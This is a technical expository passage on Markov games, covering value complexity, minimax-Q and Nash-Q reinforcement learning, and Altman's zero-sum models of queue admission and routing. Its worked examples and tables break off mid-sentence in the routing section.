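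A computer therefore cannot write out a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time unless it stores such numbers as powers. The discount factor that approximates the average payoff may have to be just as close to 1, and then the market search takes exponential time. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) nevertheless proved, in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed a solver for NP problems to do the checking. The only lower bound they list for approximation is that it is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, and this bound is no longer an obstacle to a polynomial-time algorithm.

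Deciding exactly whether the value reaches a given threshold appears to be harder. If the value contains a single square root, as in the earlier example with √41, squaring both sides settles the question. Larger games can involve sums of many square roots, and two such sums may agree to many digits before they differ. Earlier work had shown that the decision is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem not known even to be in NP.

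Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened this lower bound to PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with over a billion binary digits, so carrying out the operations to find the sign is impractical. They also improved the upper bound by showing that both "the value reaches the threshold" and "it does not" can be translated, in polynomial time, into the claim that some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

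## How can policies be learned when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Value iteration and policy iteration both need the payoffs and transition probabilities as input. A player who knows neither must learn by acting and observing the results, an approach called reinforcement learning.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, can find an optimal policy for a Markov decision process without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the expected discounted total reward from playing a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. The largest entry for state s is V(s), the estimate of the state's value. After playing a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the learner replaces Q(s, a) by (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η(r + γV(s′)), where the learning rate η is between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't need the transition probabilities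 because s′ is drawn according to them, and the samples average out over many visits. The estimates converge to the true values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and η falls to 0 slowly enough.

### Minimax-Q

In 1994 Littman extended Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The algorithm, minimax-Q, needs a larger table than Q-learning, with an entry Q(s, a, b) for every state s, learner's action a and opponent's action b.

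1. Set every Q(s, a, b) and every V(s) to 1, and let the policy π choose uniformly at random in every state.
2. In the current state s, explore with a small fixed probability by choosing an action uniformly at random. Otherwise draw the action from π.
3. Observe the opponent's action b, the payoff r and the next state s′. Replace Q(s, a, b) by (1 − η)Q(s, a, b) + η(r + γV(s′)).
4. Treat the entries for s as a matrix game and solve it by linear programming, as in value iteration. Store the learner's optimal mixed action as the policy in s and the value of the matrix game as V(s).
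5. Reduce η slightly and return to step 2.

In Raghavan's two-state game, suppose Row's table for state 1 contains the immediate payoffs 3, 0, 0 and 1, so V(1) = ¾. The players choose top and left, Row receives 3, and play stays in state 1. With γ = ½ and η = 0.2, the top-left entry becomes 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · (3 + ½ · ¾) = 3.075. Solving the matrix game again raises V(1) to about 0.755 and lowers the probability of top from 0.25 to 0.245. With enough play, the two diagonal entries approach 3.54 and 1.54, and V(1) approaches the true value of 1.07.

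Minimax-Q is a form of value iteration that updates one entry at a time from a single random sample. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended the convergence theory of reinforcement learning to two-player games. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) reduced the problem of proving that methods like minimax-Q converge to proving that simpler methods, which update all entries together, converge. The simpler version of minimax-Q converges because the Shapley operator is a contraction.

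The theorem has two conditions. The learning rates used for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so that the learner can correct any starting error and the effect of noise still shrinks to zero. The players must also take every joint action in every state infinitely often, which the learner can't ensure alone. If the opponent never plays b in state s, the entries for b in that state keep their starting values.

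### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. At each step, both choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the game carries out their moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the other player gets the ball. A goal is worth one point, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. Littman set γ to 0.9.

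An attacker has to randomise, because a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block them forever. Ordinary Q-learning always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it can't learn to randomise.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, with an exploration probability of 0.2. Two used minimax-Q and two used Q-learning, and within each pair one learner faced an opponent that moved at random and the other faced a learner of its own kind. Each policy then played three opponents:

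- the random player;
- a hand-built deterministic policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking;
- a challenger that had used Q-learning to find weaknesses in that particular policy, which no longer changed.

The first test lasted 100,000 steps. Each step had a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate discounting. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

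| Algorithm | Trained against | Random player | Hand-built policy | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies performed almost equally against the random player. Against the hand-built policy, one Q-learner did best and the other worst. Littman attributes this to luck, because the better one happened to learn a perfect defence against that opponent. The games against the challengers matter most, since the challengers search for each policy's worst case. Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger.

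The minimax-Q policies did much better, but an optimal policy would have broken even. Littman describes the stronger minimax-Q policy as only barely beatable, but it lost five of every eight games, so that description seems too favorable. It had probably not trained for long enough. The game has 760 states (380 ways to place the players, times two for who has the ball) and 25 joint actions in each, so a million steps update each of the 19,000 Q-table entries only about 53 times on average.

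In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman conceded that the experiments were small and that the paper had offered no convergence proof. Littman had also not known that Shapley proved the convergence of value iteration for these games in 1953, before the Markov decision process was invented. Separating training from testing was also flawed, because an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the game during training, and the learner may then play very badly elsewhere.

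Littman now prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds a model of the game from experience. Where it has too little data, it assumes the highest possible payoff, which leads it to visit unfamiliar states and improve the model there. In zero-sum games, its play is nearly optimal in all but a polynomial number of steps. This count includes the steps taken while learning, and there is no separate test.

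### Why the other players are a moving target

Minimax-Q requires the learner to see the opponent's actions. A simpler approach is to run ordinary Q-learning and treat the other players as part of the environment. This works if they use stationary policies, because the learner then faces a Markov decision process. But that process changes whenever the other players change their policies.

Suppose Column flips a fair coin at every step of Raghavan's game. Row learns that always playing top is best and worth 2. But Column is also learning, and finds that it loses less against top by playing right. Once Column always plays right, top is worth 0 and bottom is worth 2. Row's estimates, which were accurate while Column flipped a coin, are now wrong. When Row learns to play bottom, Column has a reason to switch to left.

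Minimax-Q avoids this problem because its entries describe the payoff and next state for a given pair of actions, which don't depend on how often the opponent chooses b. Two Q-learners still have the problem, and the convergence proof doesn't apply to them. Littman warns that they can get stuck, each with a policy that the other gives it no reason to change, although some researchers had reported great success with this kind of training.

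Critics of the soccer experiment pointed out that a learner that keeps adapting could notice when it became predictable and correct itself, so it might not need a randomised policy to guard against the worst case. Littman had already raised one difficulty with this argument in his 1994 paper: a devious opponent could teach the learner a bad policy and then exploit it.

### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tried to carry the joint-action table over to players whose aims differ. The learner keeps one table Qᵢ for each player i, including the others, and so has to observe everyone's payoffs. After joint action a in state s, it replaces each Qᵢ(s, a) by

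(1 − η)Qᵢ(s, a) + η(rᵢ + γ · Nashᵢ(s′)),

where Nashᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game that the current tables give for s′.

Nash-Q converges under either of the two narrow conditions described earlier. One is that every stage game has an outcome that is best for all players. Each player's equilibrium payoff is then the largest entry in their own table, and this maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any entry, which restores the contraction. Both conditions are hard to check before learning starts, because the stage games depend on the current estimates as well as on the game itself.

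The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two small grid games in which the stage games violated them. It always converged in the first, which has only one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In both games, agents trained with Nash-Q were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents trained with ordinary Q-learning.

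More data can't fix the method in general, because it uses samples to imitate value iteration, which can fail even with exact transition probabilities. In the game of Zinkevich and colleagues, for example, value iteration with exact probabilities doesn't reach the stationary equilibrium. Littman wrote in the retrospective that it isn't clear whether the general-sum problem can be meaningfully solved.

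### Learning at two speeds

Independent learners neither coordinate nor compute equilibria. The oldest such model is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951 for repeated matrix games. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, assumes that the opponent plays a fixed mixed action with these frequencies, and plays a best reply. The assumption is wrong because the opponent is also adapting, but Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. In matching pennies, the players keep switching between heads and tails, but the share of each tends to one half. The frequencies also converge to an equilibrium when all players have a common payoff, but Shapley found a general-sum game in which they never settle.

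Ozdaglar and colleagues explain how to use this idea in a Markov game, which is difficult because the stage games change as the players revise their estimates of the future. The players therefore learn at two speeds, adjusting quickly to each other's behaviour in the current stage games and revising the values of the states slowly. Because the stage games hardly change while the players adjust, play in each one approaches an equilibrium. The values then roughly follow the path of value iteration, and in a zero-sum game they converge.

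Versions of this method work with three levels of information. In the first, players know their payoffs and the transition probabilities and see the opponent's actions. In the second, they see only both players' actions and the results. In the third, they see only their own actions and the results, and need not know that there is an opponent. Players don't have to know that the game is zero-sum at any level.

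In a potential game, one function Φ tracks every player's gain from changing policy alone. Etesami describes a method by Maheshwari and colleagues for these games, in which players quickly update their estimates of the long-run payoffs of their own actions but change their policies slowly. Each player can then measure the effect of an action while the other players' policies barely change, and a small policy change toward more profitable actions tends to raise Φ. The proof shows that the method converges as play continues indefinitely, but not how long the players need.

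### How much data does a zero-sum game need?

The most precise results are for games with a known horizon of H steps, where H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ) in discounted games. Let S be the number of states, A the number of Row's actions and B the number of Column's, and let the payoff at each step lie between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities may vary with the step. The aim is to find a pair of policies such that, from any starting state, neither player can gain more than ε in total by deviating.

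*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, joint action and step the learner chooses. The obvious method is to sample every combination equally often, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated game by backward induction. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, H³/ε² samples of each of the SABH combinations are enough, for a total of SABH⁴/ε².

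An adaptive algorithm called Q-FTRL does better because it doesn't fill in the joint table. It works backwards from the last step, with a separate learner for each player. Each learner tries each of its player's actions against an action drawn from the opponent's current policy, so it needs data on A or B actions instead of AB pairs. Its estimates include a bonus for uncertainty, much as R-Max assumes high payoffs where data are scarce.

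| | Source of data | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate the whole game** | simulator | SABH⁴/ε² | ε up to √H |
| **Q-FTRL** | simulator | S(A + B)H⁴/ε² | ε up to H |
| **ME-Nash-QL** | self-play | SABH⁴/ε² | totals above SABH¹⁰ |
| **Minimum for any method** | simulator | S · max(A, B) · H⁴/ε² | ε up to a constant times H |

Because A + B is at most twice the larger of A and B, the amount of data needed with a simulator and two players is known up to constant and logarithmic factors. Halving ε requires four times as much data with any method.

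Q-FTRL's advantage over estimating the whole game grows with the number of players. With 100 states, ten steps, ε = 1 and five players who have ten actions each, estimating the whole game takes about 10¹¹ samples, because there are 100,000 joint actions. Q-FTRL needs about 5 · 10⁷, because its sample count depends on the sum of the players' actions, which is 50. But when the five players have different aims, it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues conjecture that for many players too, the minimum number of samples depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, rather than on the sum.

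Without a simulator, a learner can't jump to an arbitrary state. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses ME-Nash-QL, a descendant of minimax-Q that learns by playing both sides of the game. It stores only about SABH numbers and produces a single policy for each player that depends on the state and the step. The number of samples it needs has the same form as for estimating the whole game, but the guarantee holds only once that number exceeds SABH¹⁰. Setting the two expressions equal shows that this happens when ε is below about 1/H³. With ten steps, that is an error of 0.001 on a total payoff of up to 10, far more accuracy than most applications need. Another method, V-learning, has a sample count that depends on the larger of A and B in self-play instead of their product, but it needs more data when the horizon is long.

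### Regret in near-potential games

Outside zero-sum games, learners can reach a Nash equilibrium only in games with special structure. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) lists Markov potential games, games between a team and a single adversary, and some games with restricted payoffs or transitions. Etesami's 2026 results cover games that are only approximately potential games, in which players see the state and their own costs but not the others' actions.

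The measure is regret. For any joint policy, take the most that a single player could save by deviating alone, and average this gap over the course of learning. The bounds use these quantities:

- n is the number of players, and K is the largest number of actions that any of them has;
- costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, with discount factor γ;
- α is the largest difference between a player's change in total cost after deviating and the change in Φ;
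- δ is the most probability that one player's change of action can shift from some next states to others, and L = γδ/(1 − γ);
- b is the largest systematic error in the players' estimates of how much better or worse each action is than their current policy.

In the first version, all players keep their policies fixed for an episode, which lasts until play has visited every state often enough. A player who chose an action with probability p and observed a cost sample g assigns g/p to that action and 0 to the others, then subtracts g from all of them. Dividing by p corrects for the player trying some actions less often. At the end of the episode, each player averages these estimates, shifts probability towards the actions with lower averages, and keeps every probability above a small minimum so that g/p can't become too large.

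After T episodes, with high probability, the regret is at most

C · T^(−1/4) + c · [(nK(1 + L))^(1/3) · b^(2/3) + √n · K^(1/3) · (1 + L)^(2/3) · α^(1/6) + L(1 + L)]/(1 − γ).

Here c is a fixed constant, and C depends on the game, the estimation error and the permitted chance of failure, but not on T. Longer runs use longer episodes, so T episodes take on the order of T^(3/2) steps. In terms of the total number of steps N, the first term falls only like N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many steps.

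In the second version there are no episodes, and players update their policies in the current state after every step. The first term falls like T^(−2/15), where T now counts steps, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. This version also requires play to return to every state regularly. Etesami's bound is the first for this setting to give a rate at which the regret falls, whereas the earlier two-speed result guaranteed only eventual convergence.

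The other terms don't shrink with more learning, and they can be large. A player can lose at most 1/(1 − γ) by failing to deviate, so a bound above that is useless. With ten players and five actions each, the α term in the first version is informative only if α is below roughly 1/25,000, even when L is small. The last term remains even in exact potential games, where α is 0. With c = 1, it is informative only when L is below about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, this means no player's choice may shift more than about 7% of the probability of the next state.

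Etesami gets a better bound when Φ is itself a discounted sum of some function of the state and joint action. If the players can estimate how their actions affect Φ, rather than only how they affect their own costs, α appears only once in the bound, without a fractional power. An α of 0.001 then adds only 0.001 to the regret, whereas α^(1/6) would be about 0.32. The bound still includes the term for the players' influence on the transitions.

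## How does a Markov game control the admission of packets to a queue?

A controller can learn unknown transition probabilities from experience, but only if they stay the same for long enough. On a shared network, other users' traffic may slow a router down at any moment. An alternative is to plan for the worst case, as Altman (1994) does in *Monotonicity of Optimal Policies in a Zero Sum Game* by treating the unknown service conditions as an adversary who tries to maximize the controller's costs. This makes the problem a zero-sum Markov game, in which an optimal policy limits the controller's expected cost whatever the conditions turn out to be.

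### The model

The state x is the number of packets in the queue, from 0 to the buffer size L. At each step the controller chooses g, the probability that a packet arrives, and the adversary chooses b, the probability that the router finishes serving a packet. Each picks from a finite set without seeing the other's current choice. The controller can always choose g = 0 and must do so when the buffer is full. The largest g is below 1, and every b lies strictly between 0 and 1.

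Arrivals come at the start of a step and service at the end, so a packet that joins an empty queue can leave in the same step. The transition probabilities are therefore

| Next length | From x ≥ 1 | From x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | (1 − g)b | impossible |
| x | gb + (1 − g)(1 − b) | 1 − g(1 − b) |
| x + 1 | g(1 − b) | g(1 − b) |

At each step the controller pays the adversary

c(x) + θ(b) + ρ(g).

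The holding cost c(x) is increasing and convex, so each additional packet adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. The term ρ(g) is zero or negative and falls as g rises, so it rewards the controller for admitting packets. The term θ(b) is a charge for the quality of service and rises with b. The adversary is the maximiser, Row in the earlier examples, and the controller is the minimiser.

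### Why fast service has to cost something

Without the charge θ(b), the adversary would choose the lowest b in every state, because longer queues cost the controller more and slow service can only make the queue longer. The game would then reduce to a Markov decision process in which service is always slow. The same would happen if the charge were higher for slow service.

When the controller pays more for fast service, the adversary must choose between two ways of raising the controller's costs. Fast service incurs the charge immediately, while slow service keeps packets in the queue, where they cost the controller more later. If the queue is nearly empty, fast service can be worse for the controller because there are few packets to serve.

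The charge can also be too high. In *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Lagoudakis and Parr tested a learning algorithm on Altman's game. They used a buffer of 100, a discount factor of 0.95, arrival probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and service probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. The cost per step was 0.0001x² − 0.1g + 1.5b, so the adversary gains 1.05 immediately by choosing fast service. Slow service raises the chance of keeping a packet by 0.7, but an additional packet adds less than 0.02 to the holding cost per step, or less than 0.4 in total after discounting. The adversary should therefore always choose fast service, which makes the test easier than it looks. The algorithm approximated the cost of each pair of actions with a cubic polynomial in the queue length, which takes 16 numbers instead of a table of 404. After about 100 random episodes of 100 steps each, Lagoudakis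 and Parr could not distinguish its play from optimal play.

### Value iteration as a proof

Altman uses value iteration to prove what the optimal policies look like without computing them. Each round keeps the estimate of the value function increasing and convex.

For a guess f, let d(x) = f(x) − f(x − 1) be the cost of having x packets instead of x − 1, and set d(0) = 0. The guess is increasing and convex when

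0 = d(0) ≤ d(1) ≤ d(2) ≤ … ≤ d(L).

The starting guess f = 0 satisfies this. Now suppose that f satisfies it, and consider Tf, the guess after one more round.

To show that Tf is increasing, we compare the stage games at x + 1 and x. In both games, the adversary uses the mixed action that is optimal at x, and the controller uses the one that is optimal at x + 1. The adversary's change can only lower the cost at x + 1, and the controller's can only raise the cost at x, so Tf(x + 1) − Tf(x) is at least as large as the difference in cost under these actions. Both games now have the same g and b, so the terms θ and ρ cancel. The remaining difference is c(x + 1) − c(x) plus γ times an average of d-values, and both parts are nonnegative.

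Convexity requires Tf(x + 2) − Tf(x + 1) to be at least Tf(x + 1) − Tf(x). Let b be the adversary's optimal choice at x + 1, and let g₁ and g₂ be the controller's optimal choices at x and x + 2. (If a player randomises, these stand for average probabilities.) By the same kind of substitution, the first gap is at least

c(x + 2) − c(x + 1) + γ{ b[(1 − g₂)d(x + 1) + g₂d(x + 2)] + (1 − b)[(1 − g₂)d(x + 2) + g₂d(x + 3)] },

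and the second is at most

c(x + 1) − c(x) + γ{ b[(1 − g₁)d(x) + g₁d(x + 1)] + (1 − b)[(1 − g₁)d(x + 1) + g₁d(x + 2)] }.

Because c is convex, the holding-cost term in the first expression is at least as large as the one in the second. In the terms multiplied by b, the first expression has an average of d(x + 1) and d(x + 2), which is at least d(x + 1), and the second has an average of d(x) and d(x + 1), which is at most d(x + 1). In the terms multiplied by 1 − b, the first average is at least d(x + 2) and the second is at most d(x + 2). So Tf is convex too.

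An empty queue can't get shorter, so d(0) is 0, and the argument there works only because f is increasing as well as convex. When the buffer is full, g₂ is 0, so the undefined term d(L + 1) never appears.

Every guess is therefore increasing and convex, and so is the value of the game.

### From convexity to thresholds

Let d now refer to the value of the game. If the controller raises g from g′ to g″ at queue length x, the entry in the stage game changes by

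ρ(g″) − ρ(g′) + γ(g″ − g′)[b · d(x) + (1 − b) · d(x + 1)].

The bracket is the expected cost of one more packet, and it lies between d(x) and d(x + 1). At length x + 1, the corresponding bracket lies between d(x + 1) and d(x + 2), so it is at least as large, whatever the adversary does at the two lengths. Admitting packets therefore never becomes more attractive as the queue grows.

If the adversary raises b from b′ to b″, the entry changes by

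θ(b″) − θ(b′) − γ(b″ − b′)[(1 − g) · d(x) + g · d(x + 1)].

By the same argument, a longer queue never gives the adversary more reason to choose fast service. In the worst case, service therefore slows down when the queue is long.

Altman shows that the inequalities between the brackets are strict if the first packet adds to the holding cost, or if the second adds more than the first. Then every g the controller uses with positive probability at one queue length is at least as high as every g it uses at any longer length, and the same holds for the adversary's b. A player with k actions can therefore randomise at no more than k − 1 lengths. If one player doesn't randomise at some length, the other doesn't need to either, so the limit for the player with fewer actions applies to both.

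With two actions, this gives a threshold policy. The controller admits packets below some queue length, rejects them above it, and may randomise at the threshold. When both players have two actions, neither needs to randomise unless their thresholds coincide, in which case both may have to randomise at that queue length.

Without an adversary, the same convexity has the opposite effect on service. *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026) considers a controller who can choose a faster service rate in a single-server queue with random arrivals and service times. Value iteration again keeps the costs increasing and convex, but the controller uses the slow rate up to some queue length and the fast rate above it. *To Control or not to Control* (2026) explains that each additional packet adds more cost than the last, so faster service eventually justifies its own cost. But the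 admission rule keeps its form in *The Value of Service Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue* (2012), where one controller sets both the admissions and the service rate and still admits customers only up to a threshold.

### A worked queue

Take a buffer of 2 and γ = ½. The controller chooses between g = 0 (reject) and g = ½ (admit), and the adversary between b = ¼ (slow) and b = ½ (fast). At each step the controller pays the queue length, plus 0.12 if service is fast, minus 0.3 if it admits. Value iteration from 0 gives

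| Round | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 | d(1) | d(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 2.12 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.145 | 1.285 | 2.8975 | 1.43 | 1.6125 |
| Limit | 0.0333 | 1.6067 | 3.5213 | 1.5733 | 1.9147 |

In round 1 only the immediate payments matter, so service is always fast and the controller admits whenever there is room. From round 2 on, the controller admits only when the queue is empty, and service is fast only then. The stage games in the limit show why:

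| | Empty queue: admit | Empty queue: reject | One packet: admit | One packet: reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast service** | 0.033 | 0.137 | 1.666 | 1.530 |
| **Slow service** | 0.012 | 0.017 | 1.764 | 1.607 |

When the queue is empty, the controller's cost is higher under fast service whether it admits or rejects a packet, and its best reply is to admit. When one packet is waiting, the cost is higher under slow service for either action, and the best reply is to reject. When the buffer is full, the controller has no choice, and its cost is 3.521 under slow service and 3.402 under fast service.

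The formulas for a change of action give the same result. The controller should admit a packet when the expected cost of one more packet is below 0.3/(½ · ½) = 1.2. With an empty queue and fast service, that cost is ½ · 1.5733, or about 0.79. With one packet waiting and slow service, it is ¼ · 1.5733 + ¾ · 1.9147, or about 1.83.

Small changes to the payments can make both players randomise. If the charge for fast service is 0.05 and the reward for admitting is 0.25, the stage game for an empty queue has no solution in pure actions. If the controller admits, the adversary prefers slow service, and then the controller should reject. If the controller rejects, the adversary prefers fast service because it collects the charge, and then the controller should admit. In the solution, the controller admits with probability about 0.51 and service is fast with probability about 0.44. When the queue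 length is 1 or 2, neither player randomises, as Altman's theorem implies.

### Longer and unlimited buffers

A buffer larger than 2 would not change the solution of the original example. If service is slow and the controller rejects at every length from 1 up, then d(x) = 1.6 + 0.2 · d(x − 1) for x ≥ 2. These costs rise towards 2, so they stay well above the levels at which the players would switch. Altman proves in general that if the controller's threshold is far enough below the buffer size, we can shrink the buffer to any size above the threshold and the same policies remain optimal, because the controller never uses the extra room.

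Altman's *Flow control using the theory of zero sum Markov games* (1994) treats an unlimited buffer, with two actions for each player. Value iteration again leads to a stationary threshold policy that randomises in at most one state. Part of the proof is simpler because there is no full buffer to treat separately, but the holding cost can grow without limit, so the contraction argument has to use weighted distances.

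To compute a policy for an unlimited queue, we have to leave out the states beyond some cut-off. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation and Error Bounds for Zero-Sum Stopping Games with Probability Criteria*, bound the resulting error for games with a different aim, in which one player tries to maximise the probability that the total payment reaches a given limit and the other tries to minimise it. The players then need to know how much of the limit remains as well as the queue length. Wen and colleagues give each state a weight of at least 1, and assume that the expected weight shrinks by a fixed factor at every step while the game continues. The probability of ever reaching a state with weight K or more is then at most the starting weight divided by K, so leaving out only states with very large weights hardly affects the value.

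### Average costs and a game over thresholds

Altman extends the finite-buffer results to long-run average costs. Whatever the players do, the expected time until the queue empties is bounded. As γ approaches 1, the monotone policies from the discounted games therefore converge to monotone policies that are optimal for the average cost.

For unlimited buffers, the survey *Zero-sum Markov games and worst-case optimal control of queueing systems* (Altman and Hordijk, 1995) develops the tools for average costs that have no upper bound. *Optimal service control against worst case admission policies* (Hordijk, Passchier and Spieksma, 1997) studies the reverse problem, in which a server faces the worst possible admissions. In this problem, play can settle in different groups of states, which makes average costs harder to handle.

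Thresholds also make the game much easier to solve. With a buffer of 100 packets, the controller has 2¹⁰⁰ pure stationary policies but only 101 thresholds. Altman therefore replaces the Markov game with a static game in which each player chooses a threshold once.

The average cost of a pair of thresholds comes from the long-run share of time π(x) that the queue spends at each length. The queue must move from x to x + 1 as often as it moves back, so

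π(x) · (probability of moving up from x) = π(x + 1) · (probability of moving down from x + 1).

These equations, together with the requirement that the shares add up to 1, determine every π(x). In the worked queue, suppose the controller admits packets, and service is fast, only when the queue is empty. The queue then moves from 0 to 1 with probability ¼ and from 1 to 0 with probability ¼, so it spends half the time at each length. The average cost is ½ · (−0.18) + ½ · 1 = 0.41. The table gives the cost of every pair of thresholds.

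| | Controller never admits | Admits at length 0 | Admits at lengths 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Service never fast** | 0 | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| **Fast at length 0** | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| **Fast at lengths 0 and 1** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| **Always fast** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The value is 0.12. The controller never admits a packet, and the adversary charges for fast service at an empty queue. The controller gave little weight to future waiting when γ = ½, but waiting now counts in full. Even with fast service at an empty queue, choosing to admit leaves a packet waiting with probability ¼. If service is then slow, that packet stays for four steps on average, at a cost of 1 per step. The expected holding cost is therefore 1, far more than the reward of 0.3.

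In other games where each player has two actions, the players may have to randomise at a shared threshold. Altman handles this case by dividing play into cycles that begin whenever the queue reaches the threshold. The average cost is the expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length.

Many queues lack this simple structure. Chang and Marcus (2001), in *Markov Games*, note that the exact worst-case policy is then often hard to find. They suggest that the controller solve a game of limited length at every step, carry out only the first action, and start again from the new state. The resulting loss shrinks geometrically as the game gets longer. If this is too slow, the controller can guess a fixed policy for the adversary and look for a good reply, but the resulting policy may perform badly if the guess is wrong.

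### Is worst-case design too cautious?

One objection is that nobody is trying to make the queue long, so a controller that prepares for an adversary may perform much worse than it could under ordinary conditions.

In the worked queue with γ = ½, the policy that guards against the worst case admits a packet only when the queue is empty. This policy is also the best one if service is always fast, and it ties for best if service is always slow. Testing it only at constant service speeds would understate its worst-case cost. Starting from an empty queue, its expected cost is about 0.011 if service is always fast and 0 if service is always slow. The worst case is 0.033, because the adversary can collect the charge when the queue is empty and slow down service when a packet is waiting.

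The objection is stronger with different numbers. Suppose fast service carries no charge and admitting a packet earns 0.25. The adversary then always chooses slow service, and the controller's only optimal policy from an empty queue is to admit nothing, at a cost of 0. If service is actually always fast, admitting whenever the queue is empty would have earned the controller 1/7, about 0.143. If service is always slow, the same policy costs 1/13, about 0.077. Suppose the controller expects one of these two conditions to last forever and has to choose between the two policies at the start. It should admit nothing only if it thinks slow service is more than 65% likely. A more patient controller might also admit a few packets to see how quickly they leave.

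How much this matters depends on whether bad conditions coincide with long queues. Altman lets the service rate vary with the queue length partly to represent congestion, and in a congested network slow service and long queues plausibly occur together. For a router with steady, well-measured service, the worst case seems too pessimistic, and a designer should at least narrow the range of b.

A softer method is to make the adversary pay for departing from the controller's best estimate of the conditions. Jain, Lim and Shanthikumar (2010), in *On the optimality of threshold control in queues with model uncertainty*, do this for a manager who pays for each arrival, earns money for each completed job and pays to hold jobs in the queue. Nature can multiply the estimated service rate μ by a factor η, but must pay a penalty of

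θμ(1 − η + η ln η)

per unit of time, where θ is now a measure of the manager's confidence in the estimate. The penalty is 0 when η = 1 and grows as η moves away from 1 in either direction. If completing a job is worth G to the manager, nature minimises ηG + θ(1 − η + η ln η), and the solution is η = e^(−G/θ). For G = 1, nature cuts the service rate by about 10% when θ = 10 and by about 63% when θ = 1.

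Jain and colleagues use a separate confidence parameter for the arrival rate, because a manager usually knows more about the service system than about the customers. They prove by value iteration that a threshold policy is optimal at every level of confidence. So a designer who finds Altman's worst case too cautious can still use a threshold policy and change only the threshold.

*Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) offers another compromise for queues with an unknown arrival rate. It treats the rate as random. The manager knows only that the rate's distribution lies in some set, and chooses the admission threshold with the best expected benefit under the worst distribution in that set. This is less pessimistic than planning for the worst rate, and it protects the manager against relying too heavily on a small sample of past data.

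The degree of caution also depends on the adversary's information. In the example where both players randomise, letting the adversary see the controller's choice before setting the service rate would raise the cost of starting with an empty queue from 0.044 to 0.077. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) discusses a related modelling choice for a server that must decide which queue to serve. If only the arrivals are uncertain, the model shouldn't let nature tailor them to the server's decision, because arrivals don't depend on it. If the uncertainty comes from unmodelled differences in service, it may be reasonable to let nature choose separately for each action.

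Worst-case planning is also possible in games that aren't zero-sum. *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* considers several players with different aims, none of whom knows the true payoffs and transition probabilities. Each player plans for the worst case in a set of possible values, without assigning probabilities to those values, and the paper proves that an equilibrium still exists.

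## How does a Markov game route packets and share a network?

A router with two queues must choose which one a packet joins. *A Markov Game Approach for Optimal Routing into a Queueing Network* (Altman, 1994) models this as a zero-sum game between the router and the service conditions, much like the admission problem.

Both queues can grow without limit, and the state is the pair of their lengths, s = (s₁, s₂). Altman divides time into steps so short that at most one event happens in each. A packet arrives with probability λ, or the server at queue i finishes a packet with probability aᵢ. The adversary picks a₁ and a₂ from known intervals and can choose different values in each state.

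The router picks queue 1 or queue 2. It only needs to decide when a packet arrives, but Altman lets it choose at every step, as a standing instruction for the next arrival. The state then doesn't have to record whether a packet has just come in. At each step the router pays the adversary

c(s) + θ₁(a₁) + θ₂(a₂) + dᵢ,

where c is the holding cost, θ₁ and θ₂ are charges for the quality of service, and dᵢ is a charge for directing arrivals to queue i.

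### Why neither player has to randomise

Each term in this payment depends on at most one player's action. The transition probabilities split in the same way, because the router affects only where an arrival goes and the adversary affects only departures. Write s + eᵢ for the state with one more packet in queue i, and s − eᵢ for the state with one fewer. The value then satisfies

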